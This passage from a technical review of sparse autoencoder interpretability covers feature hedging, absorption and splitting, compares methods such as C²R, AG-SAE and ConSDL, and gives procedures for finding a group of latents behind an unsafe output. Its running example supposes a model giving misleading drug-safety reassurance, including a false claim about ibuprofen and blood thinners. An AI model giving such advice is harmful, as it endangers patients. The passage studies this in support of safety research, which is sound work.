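| Dictionaries most affected | Wide | Narrow |

Hedging can occur between correlated variables even when neither is the parent of the other. If misleading answers often have a confident tone, a latent for misleading advice can include part of the direction for tone and fire on confident answers that are sound. Steering with it would then change the tone too, making it harder to tell which variable caused the result. In the toy experiments, a strong enough sparsity penalty could remove this mixing when the variables were positively correlated, but not when they tended to exclude each other. In that case the latent included a negative component of the second variable's direction, which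 doesn't make it fire more often.

The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then training both the original and the enlarged version further. Old latents that had been hedging should lose the directions that the new latents now represent. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space of the new ones, minus the movement expected by chance. They used decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 showed some. In one case, adding a latent for stylesheets in web pages removed part of that latent's direction from an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that often links to stylesheets.

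Matryoshka autoencoders are especially prone to hedging because their inner levels are narrow dictionaries. If the single latent in the example above were the innermost level of a nested dictionary, it would keep firing on $p + c$ but take on some of $c$. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner levels less weight, so that in the parent's encoder, the positive share of the child from hedging roughly cancels the negative share from absorption. In a toy model with three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary.

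For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained five nested levels, ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step from the largest level to the smallest. A constant of about 0.75 gave better results on splitting and on finding known concepts than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. But one weight per level can't balance every parent-child pair, because the right balance depends on how often the two occur together.

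### Too few or too many active latents

A limit on L0 can cause a similar mixture without any L1 penalty, even in a dictionary with enough latents. Suppose there are two latents for $p$ and $c$, and only one may fire on each input. If their directions are $p$ and $c$, the input $p + c$ leaves a squared error of 1. Replacing the direction $c$ with $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ removes that error, so the limit favors a mixed latent.

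If two latents may fire, the clean dictionary and a mixed one with the directions $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$ both reconstruct the input exactly. When only $p$ is present, both latents in the mixed dictionary fire at 0.71 and their contributions to $c$ cancel. When $p$ and $c$ are both present, only the latent for the sum fires. A loss that limits the number of active latents but not their total activity is the same for both dictionaries, even though neither latent in the mixed one represents a single variable.

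So L0 can be too low or too high, and investigators don't know how many variables a real activation contains. *Feature Hedging* directly measured only part of this problem. With L0 between about 5 and 200, very low values seemed to increase hedging in batch TopK autoencoders, but dictionary size mattered much more. The spelling results described earlier better fit the claim that L0 can be wrong in both directions, because the best latent for a letter made opposite errors at low and high L0.

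### Penalising latents that take turns

As noted earlier, the L1 penalty doesn't discourage two latents with the same direction from taking turns. Jin and colleagues change this with a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularisation, or C²R, which looks at a whole batch of inputs at once. Let $Z_i$ list the activations of latent $i$ over the batch, let $j(i)$ be the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and let $\rho_i$ be their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. For $F$ latents, the penalty is

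$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

If a variable is present at strength 1 in four inputs and one latent fires on all of them, the vector of its activations has length 2. If two latents fire on two inputs each, the lengths add up to 2.83, so splitting the variable now raises the penalty. The penalty also discourages absorption, because $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ have a similarity of 0.71, while $p$ and $c$ are at right angles and incur no penalty.

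The proof supporting the method covers only the lengths. In the absorption example, the lengths alone favour separate latents only if the parent occurs more often without the child than with it. The proof has a similar condition, which held for 88% of the absorption pairs the researchers checked.

They compared C²R with three other designs, including OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. Each design had 65,536 latents, with an average of 100 active per token. In the splitting test, every design had just over one latent per letter, so the table gives the total number of extra latents across the alphabet.

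| Autoencoder | Absorption score (95% interval) | Extra latents for 26 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 2.5 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.5 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.0 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.8 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without making reconstruction worse, though Matryoshka cut it further. The evidence on splitting is much weaker, because the standard autoencoder had only 2.5 extra latents to remove and the confidence interval for its average includes the averages of all the other designs. On Llama 3 8B, C²R reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3 8B, the standard autoencoder's absorption score was already below 0.01, and all four designs had the same number of splits.

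Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could also do harm where different variables have similar directions. The ten persona latents that Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI may be an example. Training with C²R would push such latents apart or merge them, whether or not they represent one variable in the language model.

### Returning the parent's share

Shen and colleagues try to undo absorption directly. Their autoencoder, AG-SAE, alternates between training the dictionary and working out which latents are parents of which others, and a latent may have several parents. It then splits each child's decoder direction into a part along its parents and a remainder $r_c$. With one parent, whose latent has activation $z_p$ and direction $d_p$, the child's contribution $z_c d_c$ can move without changing the reconstruction:

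$$z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r_c + (z_p + \delta z_c)\,d_p$$

Here $\delta$ is the amount of the parent's direction contained in the child's direction. In the two-variable example, $d_c = (p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, $z_c = \sqrt{2}$ and $\delta = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The parent's activation therefore rises from 0 to 1, and the child keeps only $c$.

One such repair of a finished dictionary lowered full absorption from 39% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. Repeated cycles during training gave a score of 9%, compared with 13% for Matryoshka and 51% for a standard dictionary. But the method accepts a parent only if it is active on enough of the inputs where the child fires. A parent that is never active when its child fires would fail that test, so the clearest cases of absorption could go unrepaired.

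*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses repeated training to find a small core of general latents. After each run, the researchers score each latent by the size of its attribution to the model's next-word loss. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze its encoder directions and retrain everything else. During these cycles the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, so silencing one doesn't make room for another latent. This removes much of the benefit of absorption.

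After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, the procedure had selected 197 latents in both of the last two runs. Dictionaries built around these latents did better on several SAEBench tests, but because the encoders were frozen, the two runs did not select the latents independently. The selection score can also miss latents involved in rare behaviour. It is the 99th percentile of a latent's attribution over a sample of tokens, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of them scores zero, however strongly it contributes to an unsafe answer.

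### Better agreement between runs

Some researchers aim for dictionaries that come out the same on every training run. The central result of *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) is that two runs can learn identical decoder directions and still use different latents on the same input. For example, if a dictionary has the directions $p$, $c$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, one encoder can represent $p + c$ with the first two latents and another can use only the third. Both reconstructions are exact.

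To make the choice less ambiguous, Nelson and colleagues allow negative activations and penalise overlap between the directions of latents likely to fire together. They measured agreement between two runs as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. On Pythia-160M, agreement was 0.40 for a standard TopK autoencoder, 0.53 with both changes, and 0.63 with negative activations alone. A more powerful encoder, which refines its output over five steps, reached nearly perfect agreement on synthetic data but only 0.38 on Pythia, although it had the lowest reconstruction error.

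Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the learned encoder. For each input, their method, ConSDL, searches for the activations that best balance reconstruction against an L1 penalty, then refits the active ones without the penalty. Across two vision and two language models, ConSDL improved the agreement of decoder directions by 17.6% and the agreement of activations by 35.9% over the average of six other designs. Over the strongest competitor on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%.

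Greater agreement did not reduce splitting. In a vision model, one ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, including latents for fur, tails and muzzles, while two standard designs kept nearly the same general latent at both sizes. ConSDL improves the search for activations but still uses an L1 penalty, which favours splitting. It also penalises similar directions, but only among latents that fire on the same input, so the penalty doesn't affect latents that fire on different inputs. Choi and colleagues regard the finer latents as useful detail, and they may well be, but an investigator looking for one general cause would have more latents to find.

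### Does less absorption improve causal selection?

A lower absorption score would help most if a single latent then had more of the variable's effect on the output. Shen and colleagues tested this on first letters, using 416 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Ablating the leading latent for a letter changed the output by an average of 3.91 logits in their dictionary and 3.23 in a standard one. Adding the latent also had a larger effect in their dictionary, and both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters. The advantage per latent was 21% for the leading latent alone, 5% for the top two and less than 3% for larger sets. This pattern is expected if training moves part of a variable back into its main latent. But the leading latent's effect grew by only about a fifth, while the absorption score fell by more than four fifths. The study also did not compare these effects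 with those in a Matryoshka dictionary.

SAEBench has two tests in which researchers ablate selected latents and measure how a classifier's predictions change. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether the ablation stops the classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether it affects one concept's classifier without disturbing others. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TPP was 0.005 for batch TopK, 0.006 for OrtSAE, 0.023 for C²R and 0.037 for Matryoshka. Absorption and SCR ranked the four in the same order. However, C²R brought no clear gain on a third test, in which researchers try to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes.

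The link is less clear in *Feature Hedging*, where SCR kept improving as the inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary gained weight, but TPP was best at an intermediate setting. The researchers could not explain the difference. Both tests also measure effects on classifiers that read the model's activations, which may not match effects on what the model writes.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did measure the model's own answers, using the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. For each of four tasks, they selected the latents active on at least 90% of the examples, with a similar requirement for groups of related prompts. They then ablated the whole set at the last token of prompts that the model normally answers correctly. The table gives the remaining accuracy, with the number of ablated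 latents in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated word sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Give the label for a set of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity left average accuracy between 92% and 99%, so the selected latents mattered. Matryoshka had a clear advantage over TopK only on the rules task. The two had about the same effect on repeated sequences and word labels, and on translation the Matryoshka set had a somewhat larger effect but also contained two more latents. The ReLU sets had the weakest effects despite their size. The study did not measure absorption, so these differences can't be attributed to it. The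 selection rule also excludes any latent that fails to fire on more than 10% of the examples, which hides some absorption in every dictionary.

Hoang and colleagues also ablated single latents in many contexts. In all three dictionaries, few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. For instance, a latent that helps the model copy a word affects a different word each time. So even if a dictionary kept every variable in one latent, ablating or steering with that latent might not always have the same effect on the answer.

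### Using neurons instead

In November 2026, Anthropic returned to studying individual neurons, which avoids training a dictionary. Neurons are part of the language model, so two investigators who study the same model have the same units, with no dictionary size, L0 or random seed to choose. The neurons' contributions plus a fixed bias add up exactly to the output of their MLP layer, so there is no reconstruction error there. A sparsity penalty can't split a neuron or suppress it in favour of another.

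Shone and Dunlap's main finding, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, makes this choice more attractive than it seemed a few years ago. But it doesn't address the bigger problem in the search for an unsafe cause, which is that one variable can be spread across several units. Nothing in a language model's training requires it to keep "this advice is misleading" in a single neuron. If forty neurons share the signal, top-k selection can miss them all, just as it can miss forty split latents.

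The model itself could also have learned such gaps, with a general neuron staying inactive where a more specific one is active instead. These gaps would at least be properties of the model rather than of a second network, but they would mislead an investigator in the same way. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers, so other units are needed to describe information that attention heads move between tokens, such as a word's first letter.

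## How can a cause spread over several latents be found?

Neither a better dictionary nor a switch to neurons ensures that one unit carries a whole variable, so an investigator may have to look for a group. This procedure takes the dictionary as fixed:

1. Score every latent on each unsafe prompt separately, and keep any latent that ranks near the top on at least a few prompts.
2. Collect the unsafe prompts on which the leading latent is silent, and find what carries the effect there.
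3. Group latents whose decoder directions or effects are similar.
4. Ablate the whole group on new prompts, and compare the result with random groups of the same size.
5. Compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, and measure what remains without the group.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, mostly of harmless behaviour.

### Scoring each prompt and searching the gaps

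Suppose a model has given 150 misleading answers about drug safety. The investigator sets 50 aside and searches the other 100. On each prompt, the variable "misleading" adds 4 to the unsafe score and a confident tone adds 1.5.

| What carries the effect | Prompts | Effect on those prompts | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent labelled "misleading advice" | 84 | 4 | 3.36 |
| Latent labelled "blood thinners" | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
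| Reconstruction error | 6 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Latent labelled "confident tone" | 100 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The blood-thinner latent, like the earlier "drug dose" latent, has a low average but ranks first wherever it fires. Here it fires on ten false reassurances about blood thinners, including the one about ibuprofen. On the last six prompts, the tone latent ranks first but explains only 1.5 of the total of 5.5. The investigator can find the rest by also computing an attribution for the reconstruction error, $g \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score.

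When the leading latent doesn't fire, its decoder direction $d$ can help to show whether the variable is absent or the latent has a gap. In the toy example of absorption, the parent latent doesn't fire on $p + c$, but the activation $x$ still extends by 1 along the parent's direction. A large $x \cdot d$ when the latent doesn't fire therefore suggests a possible gap, though a different variable with a similar direction would also produce it. Ablating the other active latents on those prompts shows which of them is responsible for the effect. Chanin and colleagues did this for "short", and used their projection control to check that the S direction was responsible.

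Some gaps in a latent's coverage will not show up on the investigator's prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on mentions of living rooms. It ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99% of the time on English text, but 64% of the time on French translations (chance is 50%), and it did not fire on the French phrase for "living room". A search for misleading advice should therefore vary the language and wording of the prompts as well as the topic.

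### Grouping by direction and by effect

Similar decoder directions are the easiest sign that two latents belong together, but a fixed similarity cut-off such as 0.7 would exclude absorbing latents that fire strongly despite low similarity, like the one for "short". A better measure is the latent's contribution along an estimate $q$ of the shared direction, $f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot q)$, on the prompts where the leading latent does not fire.

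Comparing effects can also connect latents whose directions differ. The comparison has to use the same prompts for both latents, even where one of them is silent, because latents that never fire together otherwise look unrelated. One inexpensive way is to choose several output measures $m_1, \ldots, m_K$ and compute

$$e_i = (\nabla m_1 \cdot d_i,\; \ldots,\; \nabla m_K \cdot d_i)$$

for each latent, averaged over the prompts. Latents with similar vectors $e_i$ go into the same group. With only one measure, the tone latent and the misleading-advice latent would look alike, since both raise the unsafe score. Adding measures for warnings, hedging and enthusiasm could separate them.

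Another way to compare the effects of ablating latents is to measure them in a second dictionary at a slightly later layer. Suppose the first dictionary has absorbed "starts with S" into its latent for "short", while the second has a separate latent for each. Ablating the first dictionary's "short" latent changes both latents in the second. Ablating its general S latent on "Sam" changes only the second dictionary's S latent. Two latents that never fire together but affect some of the same later latents are therefore candidates for absorption. The search fails if the second dictionary has the same absorption, because each ablation then affects only the matching latent.

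This method did not work well when researchers tried it on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared both among those with the most similar effects and among those with the least similar. Some suggested pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Latents for two single words, such as "Barack" and "Obama", can also have similar effects without any absorption. The method may help find pairs to test, but it can't yet confirm that one latent has absorbed part of another.

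Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group latents that are active together on a handful of prompts. Ablating the group for a country or for a relation such as "capital city" changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying groups produced answers about a different country or relation. The groups captured concepts more fully than single latents did. Like the elastic net, this method works better for latents that are active together than for latents that are active on different inputs.

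### Testing the group

A random group makes a fair comparison only if its latents are active, and most latents are inactive on any given prompt. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the latents being tested. When the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic, it sometimes corrected itself partway through an answer. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero made this rarer. Setting the matched random latents to zero changed the rate from 3.8% to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error.

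Ablating a group of latents can remove an unwanted cause even when researchers don't know which of the latents matters most. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found 67 latents behind its predictions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession by reading examples, and ablated all 55 together. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. However, this result comes from a classifier built on a very small model, Pythia-70M.

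More recent work applies the idea to attribution graphs, which map how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. A graph for a short prompt can contain thousands of latents, so researchers merge related ones into "supernodes". Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated this merging for Gemma 2 2B. Their latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the MLP layers compute. They tested each latent on a few related prompts, then grouped the latents by their role and by the word they respond to or promote.

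They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified the corresponding groups for another state. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer. The table compares the groups with random latents, matched for number and layer, and with the most influential latents in the graph, up to the same total influence as the groups.

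| Question | Labelled groups | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups had an advantage because, for each pair, the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups but only the best of three random draws. This can't explain the whole difference, since 43.6% of the capital swaps still succeeded with a single combination (state and capital) at a fixed strength, compared with 0.2% for random latents at that strength. At least for factual recall, choosing latents for what they represent therefore worked far better than choosing them by influence.

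In three of the four domains, the random latents suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the new one. An investigator of unsafe behaviour who only checks that the misleading answer has disappeared may therefore be measuring general disruption, and should also check that the model now warns about bleeding. Larger groups could also do worse. For authors, amplifying and suppressing the groups for book and author succeeded in 66.7% of cases, but adding the group for the character cut this to 5.6%.

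### An interaction score

The joint effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the fall in the unsafe score when the investigator ablates every latent in the set $S$ together. The interaction score is

$$I(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(\{i\})$$

In the earlier example of redundancy, three latents each add 2 and the output is unsafe at a total of 3 or more. Count an unsafe output as 1 and a safe one as 0. Ablating any one latent has no effect, while ablating all three has an effect of 1, so

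$$I = 1 - (0 + 0 + 0) = 1$$

The positive score means that the latents are redundant, since the output continues when only one of them is removed. Any two of them also score 1, so removing two is enough to stop it. A negative score means that the latents depend on each other. For example, if an output needs both of two latents, removing either one stops it, and the score is $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$.

The sign of the interaction also depends on what the investigator measures. If the score is the total itself, each latent has an effect of 2 and all three together have an effect of 6. The interaction is then zero, because the redundancy arises in the step from the total to the output.

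An interaction score of zero doesn't rule out splitting or absorption. The latents for "misleading advice" and "blood thinners" fire on different prompts, so their joint effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects, $3.36 + 0.40 = 3.76$. Prompt-by-prompt scoring finds groups like this, while the interaction score finds latents that mask each other's effects.

Chen and colleagues observed the three patterns in GPT-2 Small, on the task of working out who receives a drink, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. This result is partly circular, because they had sorted the connections by how the model responded to similar interventions. But they also found that OR gates almost always joined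 components with the same function, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions. If latents behave similarly, a positive interaction is some evidence that they carry the same variable.

They also propose a search for redundancy that takes less computation and combines ablation with restoration. To apply it to latents, an investigator would ablate each latent on a misleading answer, then insert its value from that answer into the run that produced a sound one. A latent that matters only in the second test is probably one of several sufficient causes. In their experiments, removing circuits found this way reduced task performance more, but the circuits did not reproduce the task better when run alone. The method roughly doubles the work and would still miss the three latents above, which neither one-at-a-time test would detect.

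### Why not test every subset?

A shortlist of 40 latents has about 1.1 trillion subsets. Testing them all at a thousand ablations a second would take about 35 years, and each latent added to the shortlist doubles the time. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for a minimal circuit as known to be intractable, which is why researchers rely on approximations.

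Testing only pairs from the same shortlist takes 780 ablations, but some effects appear only in larger sets. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment didn't fall sharply until the set reached around 13 latents.

First-order attribution is cheaper still, but it can't detect interactions. Its estimate for a group is always the sum of its estimates for the members, so $I$ is zero by construction. Adding the matrix of second derivatives $H$ gives an estimate for two latents:

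$$I(\{i,j\}) \approx -f_i f_j\, d_i^{\top} H\, d_j$$

This has the right sign when an output levels off, but can be far too small. With the sigmoid from the earlier example, it gives 0.04 for two of the three latents because the curve is almost flat at the starting point, while ablating them gives 0.64.

Pruning latents one at a time has a different weakness, which is that it can leave in a group of latents that could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of minimal circuit. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single element makes it fail, subset-minimal if removing any combination of elements makes it fail, and cardinally minimal if it is the smallest circuit that works.

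Pruning latents one at a time can stop at a group that is locally minimal but still has unnecessary members. Suppose latent A adds 4 to a score, B adds 2 and C subtracts 2, for a total of 4, and a set of latents passes if it keeps the score within 1 of that total. Removing only A gives a score of 0, removing only B gives 2, and removing only C gives 6. Each removal fails the test, so pruning stops with all three latents. But B and C cancel, so A alone would give a score of 4 and pass.

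Grouping the latents first makes it feasible to test every combination of groups. If the 40 latents form five groups, there are only 31 combinations to ablate. However, a poor grouping can still mix separate causes or include latents whose effects cancel out.

### Could a supervised direction do the job?

An investigator who can label answers as misleading or sound may not need to choose latents. A linear probe, like the ones for first letters, gives one direction, $q$, for the labelled behaviour. The investigator can monitor $q$ or project it out. In the example of absorption, a probe with direction $p$ gives the same reading on $p$ and $p + c$, so absorption leaves no gap in the probe's readings.

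Kantamneni and colleagues give good reasons to take this option seriously. They compared classifiers trained on latents with standard ones trained on the original activations, using 113 datasets. Adding the latent-based classifiers to the standard methods and choosing between them on validation data slightly lowered average performance. The latent-based classifiers did not help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and they often performed worse when the text changed. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in average activation, a form of top-k selection, so splitting may account for some of the loss. But the reconstruction also discards information, which a better choice of latents can't recover.

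Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they concern only tasks such as detecting or steering a concept, where the researcher must name the concept beforehand. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they supply a long list of candidates to search. Gaps also matter less in this case, because once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label texts for that concept directly and stop relying on the latent.

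Labels that mark which answers are unsafe don't identify what caused them. A direction that separates misleading answers from sound ones may combine false reassurance, a confident tone and a missing fact about bleeding. In one dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation distinguished AI-written from human text fairly well, because the AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. A classifier could have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

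Latents are not the only way to discover such a shortcut, however. The researchers later ran an ordinary classifier over a large sample of text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They still see a possible advantage in latents, which can separate several ingredients where one direction gives a mixture. The two tools also work together, because the reading along a supervised direction splits exactly into contributions from the dictionary:

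$$x \cdot q = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot q) + b_{dec} \cdot q + (x - \hat{x}) \cdot q$$

The last term is the part of the direction that no latent represents. The other terms show which latents make up the direction, but only ablation can show which of them the model uses.

The supervised direction works better for monitoring or suppressing a known behaviour with reliable labels. Latents are more useful when the investigator has no labels yet or does not know what the labels capture. For instance, if the latents suggest that the model downplays risks, the investigator can label answers for that behaviour and train a new direction.

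### What to report

Claims about a causal latent should let readers see how much of the behaviour it explains. For the invented case, with results from the 50 answers set aside, a report could contain the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| The group | The latents for "misleading advice" and "blood thinners", with the layer, the dictionary and the selection method |
| Cases missed | 3 of 50 prompts, on which neither latent fires |
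| Joint effect | The average score falls from 5.5 to 1.74, compared with matched random pairs |
| Effect left outside | 1.74, of which 1.5 comes from tone and 0.24 from the reconstruction error |

The share of the effect that the chosen latents leave unexplained is easy to leave out, and it can be large. When Birardi and Paulo grouped 458 of the 1,182 latents in their Dallas graph, only 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer flowed through the groups. Marks and colleagues kept one circuit small enough to label by hand, for a task in which Pythia-70M chooses the right verb form, and it accounted for 21% of the model's performance.

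Their measure of this share, faithfulness, also gives a useful check. For a group $C$ in a model $M$, it is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the group ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with everything ablated. The investigator computes it once for the group and once for everything else. If $m(\emptyset)$ is zero in the invented case, the results are 0.68 and 0.32, which add up to 1. If two latents are each sufficient for an unsafe output and the group contains only one of them, both results are 1. A sum well above 1 is therefore a warning that the behaviour has another route, even when the group can produce all of it alone.
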